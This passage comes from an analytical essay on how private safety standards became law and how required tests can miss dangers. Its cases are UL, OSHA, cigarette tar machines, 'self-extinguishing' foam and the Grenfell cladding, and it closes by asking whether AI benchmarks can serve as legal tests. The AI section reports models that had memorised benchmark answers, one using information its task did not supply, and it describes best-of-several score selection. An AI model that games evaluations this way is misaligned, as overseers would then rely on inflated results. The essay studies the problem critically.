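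The bureau became Underwriters' Laboratories (UL) in 1901. Its first standard, published in 1903, covered tin-clad fire doors, because UL had by then expanded from electrical goods into fire protection. UL's own engineers wrote the standards and tested products against them. Manufacturers paid for the tests and later factory inspections in return for permission to use the UL label.

The label gained legal force mostly through local codes. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private membership body founded in 1896, publishes the National Electrical Code, which sets rules for wiring and equipment. Cheit (1990), in *Setting Safety Standards*, found that virtually every state had given that code the force of law and that city building codes frequently incorporated UL's standards. A building inspector can't take a fuse box apart and test it but can check for a label, and according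 to Cheit, inspectors' practice was to refuse approval without one.

Large retailers such as J. C. Penney added commercial pressure by writing private safety standards into their purchase orders. People in the trade told Cheit that nobody could sell an electrical appliance in the United States without a UL listing. The legal and commercial power of private codes also gave companies a reason to manipulate them against their rivals, as some did with the boiler code in the Hydrolevel case and the electrical code in Allied Tube.

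### OSHA's instant rulebook

OSHA, the workplace safety agency, had no rulebook of its own when Congress created it in 1970. The Occupational Safety and Health Act therefore gave it two years, starting in April 1971, to turn existing national consensus standards into law without the usual public notice and comment. OSHA had to adopt each standard unless it decided that doing so would not improve safety or health.

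OSHA used the shortcut within weeks. In May 1971, it issued a package that drew on hundreds of private standards and contained more than 4,000 provisions. According to Cheit, the rules covered everything from toilet seats to stepladders, and the agency enforced them "almost indiscriminately". Some of the standards were essentially defunct, but the bodies that wrote them had never withdrawn them. Outdated clauses had done little harm while companies were free to ignore them, but after 1971 an inspector could cite an employer for violating one.

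OSHA also turned some private committees' advice into obligations by replacing "should" with "shall". A federal appeals court refused to enforce one such rule, on scaffolding, in *Usery v. Kennecott Copper* (1977). The shortcut let OSHA adopt what the committee had agreed to without an ordinary rulemaking, but the committee had agreed only to a recommendation. OSHA needed an ordinary rulemaking to make it mandatory.

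In October 1978, OSHA revoked 928 provisions that it considered trivial or unrelated to safety, roughly a fifth of the original package. In 1984, it removed others because they were only advisory or repeated other rules. The episode damaged the agency's reputation for years. Cheit argues that the problem was OSHA's failure to separate the many useful standards from the rest, rather than the standards' private origin. When OSHA adopted a more carefully chosen group of private standards in 1988, it met no measurable opposition.

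### How other laboratories broke into the market

One of OSHA's early regulations accepted electrical equipment for workplaces if a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" had certified it. The regulation gave two examples, UL and Factory Mutual, the latter owned by a group of insurers. It allowed for other laboratories but provided no way for them to qualify.

MET Laboratories, a small company in Baltimore, wanted to certify equipment too. Compliance Engineering Magazine's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995) tells the story with obvious sympathy for MET and its founder, Leonard Frier. OSHA published a recognition procedure in 1973, received more than 130 comments, many of them critical, and abandoned it before acting on MET's application. The Federal Trade Commission complained in 1976 and 1977 that the rule shut out competitors. OSHA's new head, Eula Bingham, promised a solution within months,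 but five more years passed without one.

MET sued in 1982. In a settlement the following year, OSHA agreed to remove the two laboratories' names from its regulations and to publish a workable procedure by March 1984. In an analysis that January, it conceded that it had created a "duopoly", and perhaps a monopoly for equipment that only one of the two laboratories tested. OSHA missed the deadline. When MET returned to court in 1987, a government lawyer said that protecting workers mattered more than a company's competitive interests. Judge Joseph Young replied that OSHA had left MET "twisting in the wind" and ordered the agency to finish the rule within 120 days.

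To be recognized under the April 1988 rule, a laboratory had to be able to do the testing, control the use of its label through measures such as factory inspections, be independent of manufacturers and employers, and have a fair way of handling complaints. MET was the first to apply and to gain recognition under the new procedure. Its certification staff grew from one person to 25 by 1992.

UL and Factory Mutual, however, received temporary recognition for five years without meeting the same conditions. MET could certify products only to a few dozen listed standards and only from its Baltimore site. It had to apply to OSHA to add a standard, which could take months or years, while UL could use a new standard immediately. The delay mattered because courts had held that manufacturers had a duty to follow the latest standards.

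OSHA let the temporary recognition continue past 1993 while it considered UL's application for renewal, and MET sued a third time. UL joined the case and argued that a workplace safety agency had no authority to correct unfair competition. In February 1995, Judge Young ordered OSHA to finish its review promptly. By then, OSHA's lead auditor had warned that several UL programmes, in which manufacturers did some of their own testing, appeared to go beyond the rules. A month after the order, OSHA published an interpretation of the rules that allowed such programmes. OSHA's *Underwriters Laboratories Incorporated* (1995) then found UL's programmes acceptable under that interpretation.

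More than ten laboratories had recognition by 1995, and the magazine reported lower prices and much shorter waits. UL still held at least 80% of the market for certifying finished electrical equipment and well over 90% for components. MET had ended the legal privilege in court, but newcomers still lacked the familiarity that UL had built among inspectors and buyers over a century. OSHA's dependence on UL also limited what it could do about UL's compliance, because refusing to recognise a laboratory that had certified most of the country's equipment would have disrupted billions of dollars of trade.

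### Cheit's comparison of public and private standards

The case for adopting a private standard depends partly on what the government would write itself. To compare public and private standards, Cheit looked for products and activities that both a federal agency and a private body had tried to make safe. He chose four pairs of standards, conducted 72 interviews in 1984 and 1985, and attended a meeting where a private committee revised its standard.

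He called a standard reasonable if credible evidence suggested that it had more than trivial benefits at a cost not far out of proportion to them. He avoided finer rankings because the data on costs and injuries were too weak.

| Hazard | Federal standard | Private standard |
|---|---|---|
| Dust explosions in grain elevators | OSHA: reasonable | NFPA: too lax |
| Fires aboard aircraft | Federal Aviation Administration: too strict | NFPA: too strict |
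| House fires from woodstoves | Consumer Product Safety Commission: too strict | UL: reasonable |
| Carbon monoxide and burns from gas space heaters | Consumer Product Safety Commission: reasonable | American Gas Association: reasonable |

The private standard for grain elevators fits the common suspicion that industry writes weak rules for itself. Airborne grain dust can explode, and US grain facilities averaged 23 explosions and 12 deaths a year between 1976 and 1987. The NFPA committee concentrated on removing sparks and other ignition sources. It did little about the dust itself, because grain companies regarded cleaning as management's business. Its standard also covered only new buildings, which were at most a few percent of elevators. OSHA limited accumulated dust in existing elevators as well as new ones, but took almost ten years to finish the rule.

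The private standard for hand-held fire extinguishers on aircraft was stricter than the government's. The engineers who wrote it never explicitly discussed cost, and officials at the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) privately admitted that they could not justify it economically. The Federal Aviation Administration required smoke detectors within a year of a fatal fire on an Air Canada flight, but it dismissed doubts about whether household detectors would work reliably on a plane.

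UL's woodstove standard set detailed construction requirements but did not address creosote, a flammable deposit that builds up in chimneys. UL's engineers tested stoves under such controlled conditions that they could not produce any creosote. The Consumer Product Safety Commission added a rule on warning labels, but Cheit found no evidence that it had a measurable benefit. Proposing the rule may have done more good than the rule itself, since the share of stoves with a safety certificate rose sharply after the proposal.

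The space heaters show how the two kinds of body could compensate for each other's weaknesses. An unvented gas heater releases its exhaust into the room and can produce carbon monoxide when fresh air runs short. The Commission estimated that the heaters caused as many as 70 deaths a year, which the industry disputed, and was preparing to ban them. At a hearing in 1978, a European manufacturer described a sensor, used in European heaters since 1961, that turned the heater off when oxygen fell too low.

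The American Gas Association's laboratories already had a test for the sensor, which had to shut off the heater before oxygen fell below 18% of the air, but they treated the sensor as optional. Many manufacturers feared lawsuits if a sensor failed, whereas a court would probably blame the owner for a poisoning if the heater had no sensor. Under pressure from the Commission, the private committee agreed to require the sensor once the association decided that a suitable device was available, but did not say when that would be.

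The Commission copied the technical requirement almost entirely and added a date. Nobody could fully explain where the 18% figure came from, and government scientists checked it by testing the sensors, which shut off at between 18.2% and 20.4% oxygen. Carbon monoxide averaged 37 parts per million at that point, below the 50 that OSHA then permitted in workplaces. The sensor became standard equipment, and several of the association's staff told Cheit privately that their laboratories would never have required it otherwise. Private engineers supplied the test method and the pass mark, and a government agency checked the mark and made it binding.

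Neither the private committees nor the Commission was better informed overall. The committees knew more about how products worked, while the Commission took years to separate the different kinds of space heater in its injury statistics. But the Commission collected reports from hospital emergency rooms every day, which no private body could match. The gas association's accident-reporting network passed only one report to a standards committee in 1985. Companies had little reason to share accident records, since an injured customer might use them in court. Government laboratories also did more of the research on whether new safety devices would work.

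Private bodies were better than agencies at keeping standards up to date. They usually acted before a serious accident and revised their standards regularly, although a committee could postpone a difficult question from one revision to the next. Agencies tended to act after a disaster and then leave the rule alone, because another rulemaking would take too much effort.

Eight standards are too few to show how often private rules are good enough to become law. Cheit also chose private bodies with strong reputations and left out trade associations, which he considered the least likely to serve the public. His results therefore suggest what private standard-setting can achieve at its best, though one of the four private standards still barely addressed the main danger.

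### Accidents, insurers and inspectors

Visible accidents helped turn private rules into law, but a high death toll was not enough. The *Sultana* killed more than 25 times as many people as the Brockton explosion, yet it did not lead to a national boiler code. By the time of the Brockton explosion in 1905, engineers and insurers had studied boilers for decades and had construction standards that a state could consult, so a willing legislature could act within a few years.

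Insurers helped to build that knowledge because they paid for failures regardless of who made the equipment. Hartford counted explosions and wrote standards, and Chicago's fire insurers financed a laboratory after Merrill showed them how useful an inspection could be. Insurers could also refuse coverage, which gave owners a reason to follow private rules before any law required it. In Cheit's case studies, insurers were still pressing UL to tighten its requirements for metal chimneys.

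Inspectors needed rules they could apply quickly and defend if an owner objected. The boiler stamp and the UL label met that need. OSHA's new inspectors needed thousands of such rules almost immediately. This demand gave private bodies influence, but also a reason to maintain their standards. The NFPA's grain elevator standard had no such users. The association's liaison to the committee could not name any company or organisation that relied on it, and the committee had little to lose by leaving it weak.

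## What happened when dangerous products could pass the required test?

A test with legal force can miss a serious danger, much as UL's woodstove test missed creosote. Missed dangers had more serious consequences in the cases of cigarettes, foam plastics and the cladding on Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats where a fire killed 72 people in June 2017. The manufacturers of all these products could cite a recognised test.

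### Filter holes and the smoking machine

The EU's Tobacco Products Directive limits the smoke from one cigarette to 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide. Laboratories measure these amounts with a machine that puffs on a lit cigarette and collects the smoke. The Directive relies on ISO standards for the procedure, in which the machine takes a 35-millilitre puff once a minute.

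Many cigarette filters have tiny ventilation holes. The holder on the ISO machine leaves them open, so part of each puff is fresh air drawn through the side of the filter, and the machine collects less tar. But smokers cover the holes with their fingers, as Euronews (2018) reported, and with their lips. They also take larger and more frequent puffs than the machine does. A manufacturer can therefore lower the official reading by adding holes, without lowering a smoker's intake by nearly as much.

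RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, tested 100 cigarette brands in 2018 using the Canadian Intense method, which tapes the holes closed. It found between 2 and 26 times as much tar as manufacturers had reported using the ISO method. All but one of the cigarettes exceeded the legal limits, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tar, nicotine in cigarettes far exceed official test results* (2018).

*What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (RIVM, 2023) reports tests of every filter cigarette sold in the Netherlands, this time using the World Health Organization (WHO) Intense method. That method also blocks the holes, and the machine takes a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds. Averaged over 20 cigarettes of each brand, tar was 1.7 to 17 times the ISO figure, nicotine 1.2 to 11 times and carbon monoxide 2 to 15 times. Even with an allowance for measurement error, every brand exceeded the limits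 for tar and carbon monoxide, and only three met the nicotine limit.

| Brand | Tar by the ISO method | Tar by the WHO Intense method |
|---|---|---|
| Marlboro Red | 10 mg | 28 mg |
| Karelia S crème | 3 mg | 30 mg |
| Gauloises Brunes | 10 mg | 17 mg |
| Marlboro Prime | 1 mg | 17 mg |

RIVM's figures for these four brands show that the ISO method can also mislead someone who only wants to compare cigarettes. Karelia S crème has less than a third of Marlboro Red's tar by the ISO method but slightly more by the WHO method. Gauloises Brunes has ten times the tar of Marlboro Prime by the ISO method, but the two gave the same result by the WHO method, in which the filter holes are blocked.

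The WHO method still only imitates smoking with a machine, and it may overstate the intake of people who leave some of the holes uncovered or take small puffs. RIVM argues that it should be put into law because it comes closer to what smokers do.

### Attempts to change the method

The Dutch government doubted the ISO method before RIVM published either study. In October 2017, the health secretary, Martin van Rijn, asked the European Commission for a more realistic one (DutchNews.nl, *Calls for new European method to measure cigarette harm*, 2017). By May 2018, RIVM and the Dutch food safety regulator were preparing to leave two committees that advised on measuring emissions, because they thought tobacco companies had too much influence there (DutchNews.nl, *Dutch health bodies pull out of tobacco-dominated monitoring groups*, 2018).

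In 2018, campaigners brought a civil action in Rotterdam demanding that the regulator enforce the limits with a new measuring procedure, according to Génération Sans Tabac's *Tar levels in cigarettes fifteen times higher than legal limits*. In November 2022, the judges found "strong indications" that filter cigarettes on sale broke the limits. They gave the regulator six weeks to start ensuring compliance, according to DutchNews.nl's *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules* (2022).

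In April 2026, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that anyone checking cigarettes against the limits must still use the ISO methods. IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’* summarises the judgment, which also dealt with public access to the standards. Almost eight years after RIVM's first results, a cigarette could still comply with a 10 mg tar limit even if it released 30 mg in a more realistic test.

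One difficulty is that a pass mark means little without its test method. If the EU adopted the WHO method and kept the present limits, no filter cigarette in RIVM's 2023 study would be legal. If it raised the tar limit to 30 mg to keep the same brands on sale, it would appear to weaken a health rule, although smokers would inhale no more than before. Legislators might reasonably want either result, but they would have to decide on the limit as well as the machine setting.

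### "Self-extinguishing" foam

Builders use foam plastics such as polyurethane and polystyrene as insulation. By 1970, the industry was describing some foams as "self-extinguishing", as in Pruitt's Dow Chemical conference paper, *Self-Extinguishing Characteristics of Flame Resistant Flexible Urethane Foam* (1970). The industry based these descriptions on small laboratory tests, including ASTM's D1692. A technician laid a strip of foam horizontally, held a flame to one end and recorded how far and how fast the strip burned. If the flame died before reaching a mark near the other end, the foam qualified as self-extinguishing.

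J. J. Keller (2022), a publisher of compliance guides, describes D1692 as a screening procedure for comparing the relative flammability of plastics. It could help a chemist choose between two recipes, but it was a poor predictor of how a plastic would burn in a building, because a small strip loses most of its heat to the surrounding air. On a wall covered with foam, hot gases rise and heat the material above them, and burning surfaces heat each other. A foam that stopped burning in the test could therefore spread a fire quickly through a room.

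In 1973, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, took action against plastics manufacturers, their trade association and ASTM. Materials Engineering reported this in August in *FTC Says Plastics Are a Serious Fire Hazard* (1973). By June 1974, 26 manufacturers had agreed to a settlement that the FTC provisionally accepted. The order prohibited deceptive safety claims and required the companies to warn future customers as well as past ones, whose buildings already contained the foam. The companies also had to provide $5 million for a committee to develop reliable flammability tests.

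Building code officials needed the warning too. *Plastics Industry Makes Peace With FTC* (1974), in Building Official and Code Administrator, reported the order to them that November. ASTM's fire-test methods now state that they measure how a material responds under controlled conditions and don't by themselves cover everything needed to assess the hazard of a real fire.

The FTC also proposed a rule on fire-safety claims for a wider range of plastics and approved an investigation of several standards and certification organisations. Progress was slow, and in *Flammability of Plastics* (1974) the FTC postponed a public hearing and extended the time for comments.

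In December 1978, the FTC went further and proposed a general rule on how private bodies develop standards and certify products. It heard 200 witnesses and compiled a record of roughly 90,000 pages. But in 1980, Congress removed its power to make rules against unfair or deceptive practices in this field. *Procedures for Standards and Certification Rulemaking* (Schroeder, 1981) explained that the agency could still consider a rule based on unfair competition. The agency had not reached any conclusions by that time. Congress had also asked it to consider voluntary guidelines and to avoid duplicating OMB's Circular A-119.

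ASTM withdrew D1692 in 1976, but federal law still relies on it. Liquid hydrogen is cold enough to condense air, and OSHA's hydrogen rule requires any insulation on pipes carrying it to be "rated nonburning" under the test's 1968 edition (eCFR, *§ 1910.103 Hydrogen*, as of August 2026). OSHA adopted the rule in 1971 as part of a package, and several of the other documents it cites also date from the 1960s.

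Air that condenses inside the insulation can enrich it with oxygen, which makes materials burn more readily than they would in an ordinary laboratory. The rule reduces this risk by requiring a vapour-tight outer covering, and it lets employers protect workers by other means, so the outdated reference may have done little harm. Even so, fifty years after ASTM withdrew the test, an employer who wants to use insulation must still show that it has the rating.

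### The panels on Grenfell Tower

The BBC's *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths* reports that builders clad Grenfell Tower during a refurbishment in 2016. The cladding panels, Arconic's Reynobond 55 PE, had a 3 mm core of polyethylene, which burns readily, between two 0.5 mm aluminium sheets. The public inquiry into the fire found that these panels were the main reason the flames spread so fast.

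English building regulations required outside walls to resist the spread of fire adequately. The government's guidance, Approved Document B, gave designers ways to meet that requirement. For buildings over 18 metres tall, they could use products with either the British Class 0 rating or the European Class B rating.

The two ratings came from different tests. For the British Class 0, laboratories used small-scale tests of how far flame spread across a product and how much the product contributed to a fire. For the European Class B, a laboratory assembled the panels as a builder would, exposed them to a gas flame and measured the heat they gave off. It based the rating on at least three specimens.

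In December 2004, the French building research centre CSTB ran the European test for Arconic on two versions of the panel. One had flat panels riveted to a frame. For the other, a fabricator had folded the panels into shallow "cassettes" that hung from hidden rails, the form later used at Grenfell. The riveted version appeared to reach Class B. CSTB stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the heat release had exceeded 400 kilowatts. Folding the panels required cuts in the aluminium that exposed more of the polyethylene, and the cassettes could also trap the polyethylene as it melted.

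The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) reports that Arconic's staff treated the cassette failure as a rogue result but did not repeat the test to check. Arconic then told customers that the panels were Class B regardless of how builders fixed them. The panels with a plain polyethylene core did not reach Class B in any of Arconic's later tests, and the inquiry concluded that by 2011 Arconic knew the 2004 failure was not a rogue result.

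The test result for the riveted system was also doubtful. Claude Wehrle, who handled certification for Arconic, wrote in a 2016 email about "arranging" the system to pass. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry could not establish exactly what he meant, but it noted that the specimen had an air gap of at least 50 mm behind the panels. Later tests used a more realistic gap of 20 mm.

Arconic also had a warning from outside the company. At a presentation in Oslo in September 2007, its marketing manager, Gérard Sonntag, heard a consultant compare 5,000 square metres of polyethylene-cored panels to a truck carrying 19,000 litres of oil. The consultant asked who would be responsible if such a building caught fire and killed 60 or 70 people. The consultant may have wanted to promote a rival product, but Sonntag took him seriously enough to recommend that Arconic assess the cost of selling only its fire-retardant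 version.

### How the panels got their certificate

Arconic needed a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certification body, to sell the panels for British housing projects. Its contract with the BBA required it to disclose all available test data. Wehrle sent the test result for the riveted panels, which he called "the fire reaction certificate for our product Reynobond PE", and withheld the result for the cassette panels. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found this deliberately dishonest. Wehrle refused to testify in person, citing a French law on giving evidence abroad, so the Inquiry based its finding on his emails, his written statement and other documents.

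The BBA made the concealment easier. CSTB's report limited the Class B rating to riveted panels, but the BBA did not ask for separate results for cassettes. It let clients decide what it would assess unless it had a good reason to object, and it agreed to certify the panel as a general product. It also accepted all of Wehrle's proposed wording for the drafts. It asked BRE, a specialist fire-testing laboratory, for advice about the back of the panel, but dropped the request when Arconic supplied results for a solid aluminium sheet.

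The BBA issued the certificate in January 2008, writing that both versions of the panel "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface". The British test results it cited came from the fire-retardant version. A BBA manager later explained that the phrase reflected the government's guidance, which accepted either Class 0 or the European Class B. But passing the European test did not show that the panel would pass the British ones. In April 2014, Arconic sent the certificate to Harley, the cladding contractor for Grenfell Tower.

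Arconic argued that each building's designer was responsible for choosing suitable materials. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry partly agreed but said that designers could not take account of a failure that Arconic had hidden from them. Claude Schmidt, who testified for the company, accepted that the result would probably have stayed secret if the tower had not burned.

### The insulation and the test house

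The main insulation behind the panels was Celotex RS5000, a plastic foam. Its maker wanted to sell it for tall buildings and relied on BS 8414, a fire test of a complete wall. Laboratory staff build a wall more than eight metres high, light a fire at its base and record the temperature further up. A pass applies only to the exact combination of materials in that wall.

The first wall Celotex tested at the laboratory, the Building Research Establishment (BRE), failed early in 2014. For a second test in May, Celotex added fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards near the temperature sensors. The wall passed, BRE's report did not mention the boards, and Celotex marketed the foam as acceptable for buildings over 18 metres. The NZ Herald reports that the inquiry's chairman described manufacturers' efforts to manipulate tests and mislead the market, and said BRE "was complicit in that strategy" in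 the case of RS5000. Global Insulation's *Final report on Grenfell Tower fire released* says the inquiry also accused Celotex of making "false and misleading claims" to Harley.

Celotex was trying to compete with Kingspan's K15, another foam insulation. Kingspan had promoted K15 for tall buildings in general based on a 2005 test of one particular wall, although later tests with a changed version of the product went badly. Builders used only a little K15 at Grenfell, but the Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that the way Kingspan tested and marketed it had encouraged unethical practices among suppliers of insulation for tall buildings.

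The government privatised its laboratory BRE in 1997. Manufacturers then paid for tests and could bring BRE further work, while the designers and residents who relied on the results paid nothing. Senior BRE staff advised Celotex and Kingspan on how to satisfy the test criteria, so the laboratory was judging walls that its own staff had helped to improve. Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report* notes that the inquiry also criticised the BBA and Local Authority Building Control, which had issued certificates for both foams.

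The government had evidence that Class 0 was unreliable long before the fire. In 2001, BRE ran a large-scale test for the government on panels with a polyethylene core, and the panels burned violently. The government did not publish the result and kept Class 0 in its guidance. Cuffe reports in *Failed by incompetence, calculated dishonesty and greed* that the inquiry concluded central government had been "well aware" of the risks.

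In December 2018, the government banned combustible materials from the outside walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres tall. It removed Class 0 from the guidance in March 2025, almost 24 years after the test at BRE.

### Four kinds of failure

A dangerous product can pass a required test because the test was poor or because of what people did before or after a good test, and the two causes have different remedies.

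| Failure | Clear example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The test does not match how people use the product | Smokers cover filter holes that the machine leaves open | A more realistic test, with a new pass mark |
| Someone designs the product or specimen for the test | Celotex put fire-resistant boards near the sensors | Inspectors buy ordinary products and check what the laboratory tests |
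| The seller reports only favourable results | Arconic withheld the cassette test | A duty to disclose every test, with penalties |
| The legal reference outlives its evidence | OSHA still cites a foam test that ASTM withdrew in 1976 | A review date, after which the agency must renew or remove the reference |

A test can fail to reflect real use without anyone being dishonest. The people who chose the ISO machine's puff may have wanted only a procedure that every laboratory could repeat. But once a limit depends on that procedure, manufacturers have a reason to look for features that lower the machine's reading more than the user's exposure. Filter holes do this whether a company adds them to pass the test or to make the smoke milder.

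Selective reporting is harder to detect from a published result, because the result may be accurate. Someone reading the report on the riveted test could not have known that a cassette test existed. A developer could do the same with the dose test by running it on several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Checking that score would not reveal the others, so an auditor would need the company's records of every run.

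Changing a test frequently makes it harder for sellers to design products just to pass it, but it also makes regulations more likely to cite an outdated edition.

### The case for an imperfect common test

A flawed test may still be better than none. Smokers differ too much for any single machine setting to match them all, but regulators need a procedure that gives the same result in different laboratories. If each tobacco company could choose its own puff size, officials would struggle to enforce any limit. Even the lenient ISO method detected violations, and DutchNews.nl's *Four in 10 cigarettes break rules on tar and nicotine* (2019) describes tests in which some cigarettes had almost 30% more tar than the law allowed.

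The Dutch regulator fined nobody in that case, even though the test had produced usable evidence. It cited its margins of error, 20% for tar and nicotine and 25% for carbon monoxide, but a 20% margin does not obviously excuse an excess of almost 30%.

Grenfell more strongly supports common tests. The European test required a laboratory to burn panels in the form builders would install, and it exposed the danger of the cassettes more than twelve years before the fire. If the BBA had seen that result, it would have had good reason to refuse the certificate or restrict it to riveted panels. Abolishing the test because Arconic abused it would have removed the best early warning available.

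The defence is weaker when a pass makes people less careful. Buyers might ask how an untested foam behaves in a fire, but think they already know if the foam is called "self-extinguishing". The FTC's settlement with the plastics manufacturers required warnings and stopped the misleading claims straight away, while making the industry pay for better tests.

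## Can AI evaluations be repeated and trusted as product tests can?

Regulators kept the ISO smoking machine partly because different laboratories could get the same reading from the same cigarette. A test that decides whether a company may sell its product should be repeatable, so that one laboratory testing the same thing twice gets nearly the same result, and reproducible, so that a second laboratory following the same instructions gets a result close to the first's. It also has to be valid, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure, and the smoking machine test did not meet this requirement.

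A legal test must also stay useful for longer than it takes to write into law. Several leading AI benchmarks have stayed useful for less than two years, while an ISO standard usually takes about three years to write. Even the unusually fast toy statute takes 180 days to turn ASTM's notice into a binding requirement.

### How laboratories measure agreement

Standards bodies check reproducibility by running the same test in several places. An organiser sends samples from one batch of material to a group of laboratories, and each tests its samples several times by the written method. The organiser then works out how much the results vary within a laboratory and how much they vary when they come from different ones. The second figure is the between-laboratory standard deviation, s, and it gives the reproducibility limit:

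R = 2.8 × s

If two laboratories test the same material properly, their results should differ by more than R only about one time in 20. The factor of 2.8 is 1.96 × √2, rounded, because the difference between two independent results has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single result, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean.

Suppose eight evaluators run the dose test on the same model, and the standard deviation of their scores is 0.5 percentage points. R is then 1.4 points. One evaluator could report 98.6% and another 97.2%, so the model would pass with one and fail with the other even though both followed the instructions. A ministry that knew R could order a second test for any model close to the pass mark, but AI benchmark developers are not obliged to measure R.

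Evaluations of the same AI model can differ because evaluators choose the instructions that go with each question, the tools the model may use, how long it may work and which software grades the answer. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page for a coding benchmark, uses 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones the research group validated on its own computers. Epoch also made major changes in February 2026 to the software that connects models to the tasks, so a score from January may not match one from March.

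On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation, one model's scores with two set-ups differed by about 30 points. The Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that leading models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models but 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Both scores are correct. The higher score is probably a better guide to what a determined customer could get out of the model, and the lower one is fairer for comparing it with rivals. A law that applied to models scoring above 90% would cover Astra if it was tested with the adapted set-up but not with the standard one, and the drafters might not have thought to specify which to use.

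### What a score of 493 out of 500 proves

A model that answers 493 of the 500 dose questions correctly scores 98.6%, above the 98% pass mark. But the questions are only a sample of those that nurses might ask, and another 500 would probably have produced a slightly different score. The Wilson interval is a common way to express this uncertainty for percentages close to 0 or 100:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

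Here p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For p = 0.986 and n = 500, the interval runs from about 97.1% to 99.3%. That range includes the 98% pass mark, so the score does not establish that the model's true accuracy meets it.

Some models that should fail will pass by luck. A model with a true accuracy of 97.5% makes 12.5 errors on average, but it passes if it makes ten or fewer, which happens about 29% of the time. If the developer can make five independent attempts, each with fresh questions, and submit the best, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 82% without any cheating. The rule would therefore need to limit the number of attempts and require developers to register each one before it starts.

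The ministry could instead require the whole interval to lie above 98%. With 500 questions, a model would need 497 correct answers, and one whose true accuracy was 98.6% would pass only about 8% of the time. The ministry would therefore reject many good models in order to exclude bad ones. With about 2,100 questions, a score of 98.6% would be enough, but experts would have to write and check the extra 1,600.

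Even these figures understate the true uncertainty, because they are calculated as if each error were independent. A model that misreads the units for one drug may get every question about that drug wrong.

A more precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, discuss an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. If two people in 1,000 have melanoma, an app that always answers "no" is also right 99.8% of the time. They point out that machine-learning researchers mostly design tests to compare models, whereas a regulator must decide whether one model is good enough for a particular use.

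### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in software. The model receives a description of the fault and the unrepaired code, which it then changes. Hidden checks then test whether the repair works. OpenAI published the 500 tasks in August 2024, after having each of 1,699 candidates reviewed by three software engineers. Developers routinely reported scores on it when they released new models.

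OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) urged developers to stop using the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws. In one, the hidden checks required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name could fail.

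That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any flaws in the tasks OpenAI didn't audit. A model that solved every task except these would score less than 84%, only about three points above the best result at the time.

Some models had also seen the answers. The tasks come from public software projects, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce original fixes or details of the task descriptions, and Google's could do so from only a task's identification number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included information from the software's release notes that the task did not supply.

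A law that set a pass mark of 90% would have favoured models that had memorised the answers, because other models could hardly have scored that high. Such a law would also have been hard to fix. OpenAI recommended replacing the benchmark with a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro, and *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, says the center switched its public dashboard to the new benchmark for "a clearer signal". But the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

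OpenAI then audited the replacement. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with a final human check marked 200 tasks as broken, while a separate group of engineers marked 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The top model had scored 80.3%, which is more than the share of sound tasks, so it must have passed some broken ones. Some of the checks accepted incomplete repairs. The ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. An agency that had followed OpenAI's February recommendation might still have been reading public comments when OpenAI withdrew it.

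These audits are also a reason for some optimism. OpenAI notes that better models make it practical to inspect thousands of prompts, checks and attempted solutions, which used to cost too much. An agency could require such an audit before adopting a benchmark. It could also keep the questions secret, but that would make the test harder for the affected companies and patients to judge.

### Dangerous abilities and hidden misbehaviour

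Lawmakers worry more about models that could cause a catastrophe than about failed software repairs, and catastrophic risks are harder to test. One widely used measure, METR's time horizon, estimates the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, based on how long people take to complete a set of tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The estimated doubling rate of time horizons changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model rated at 100 hours might therefore have a horizon anywhere between about 43 and 230 hours. The measure is precise enough for following a trend, but not for a law that imposes duties at exactly 100 hours.

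The tasks can also leak. About 34% of the tasks in HCAST, a collection METR draws on, have public solutions, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. It is unclear how many of these METR used for its time horizons.

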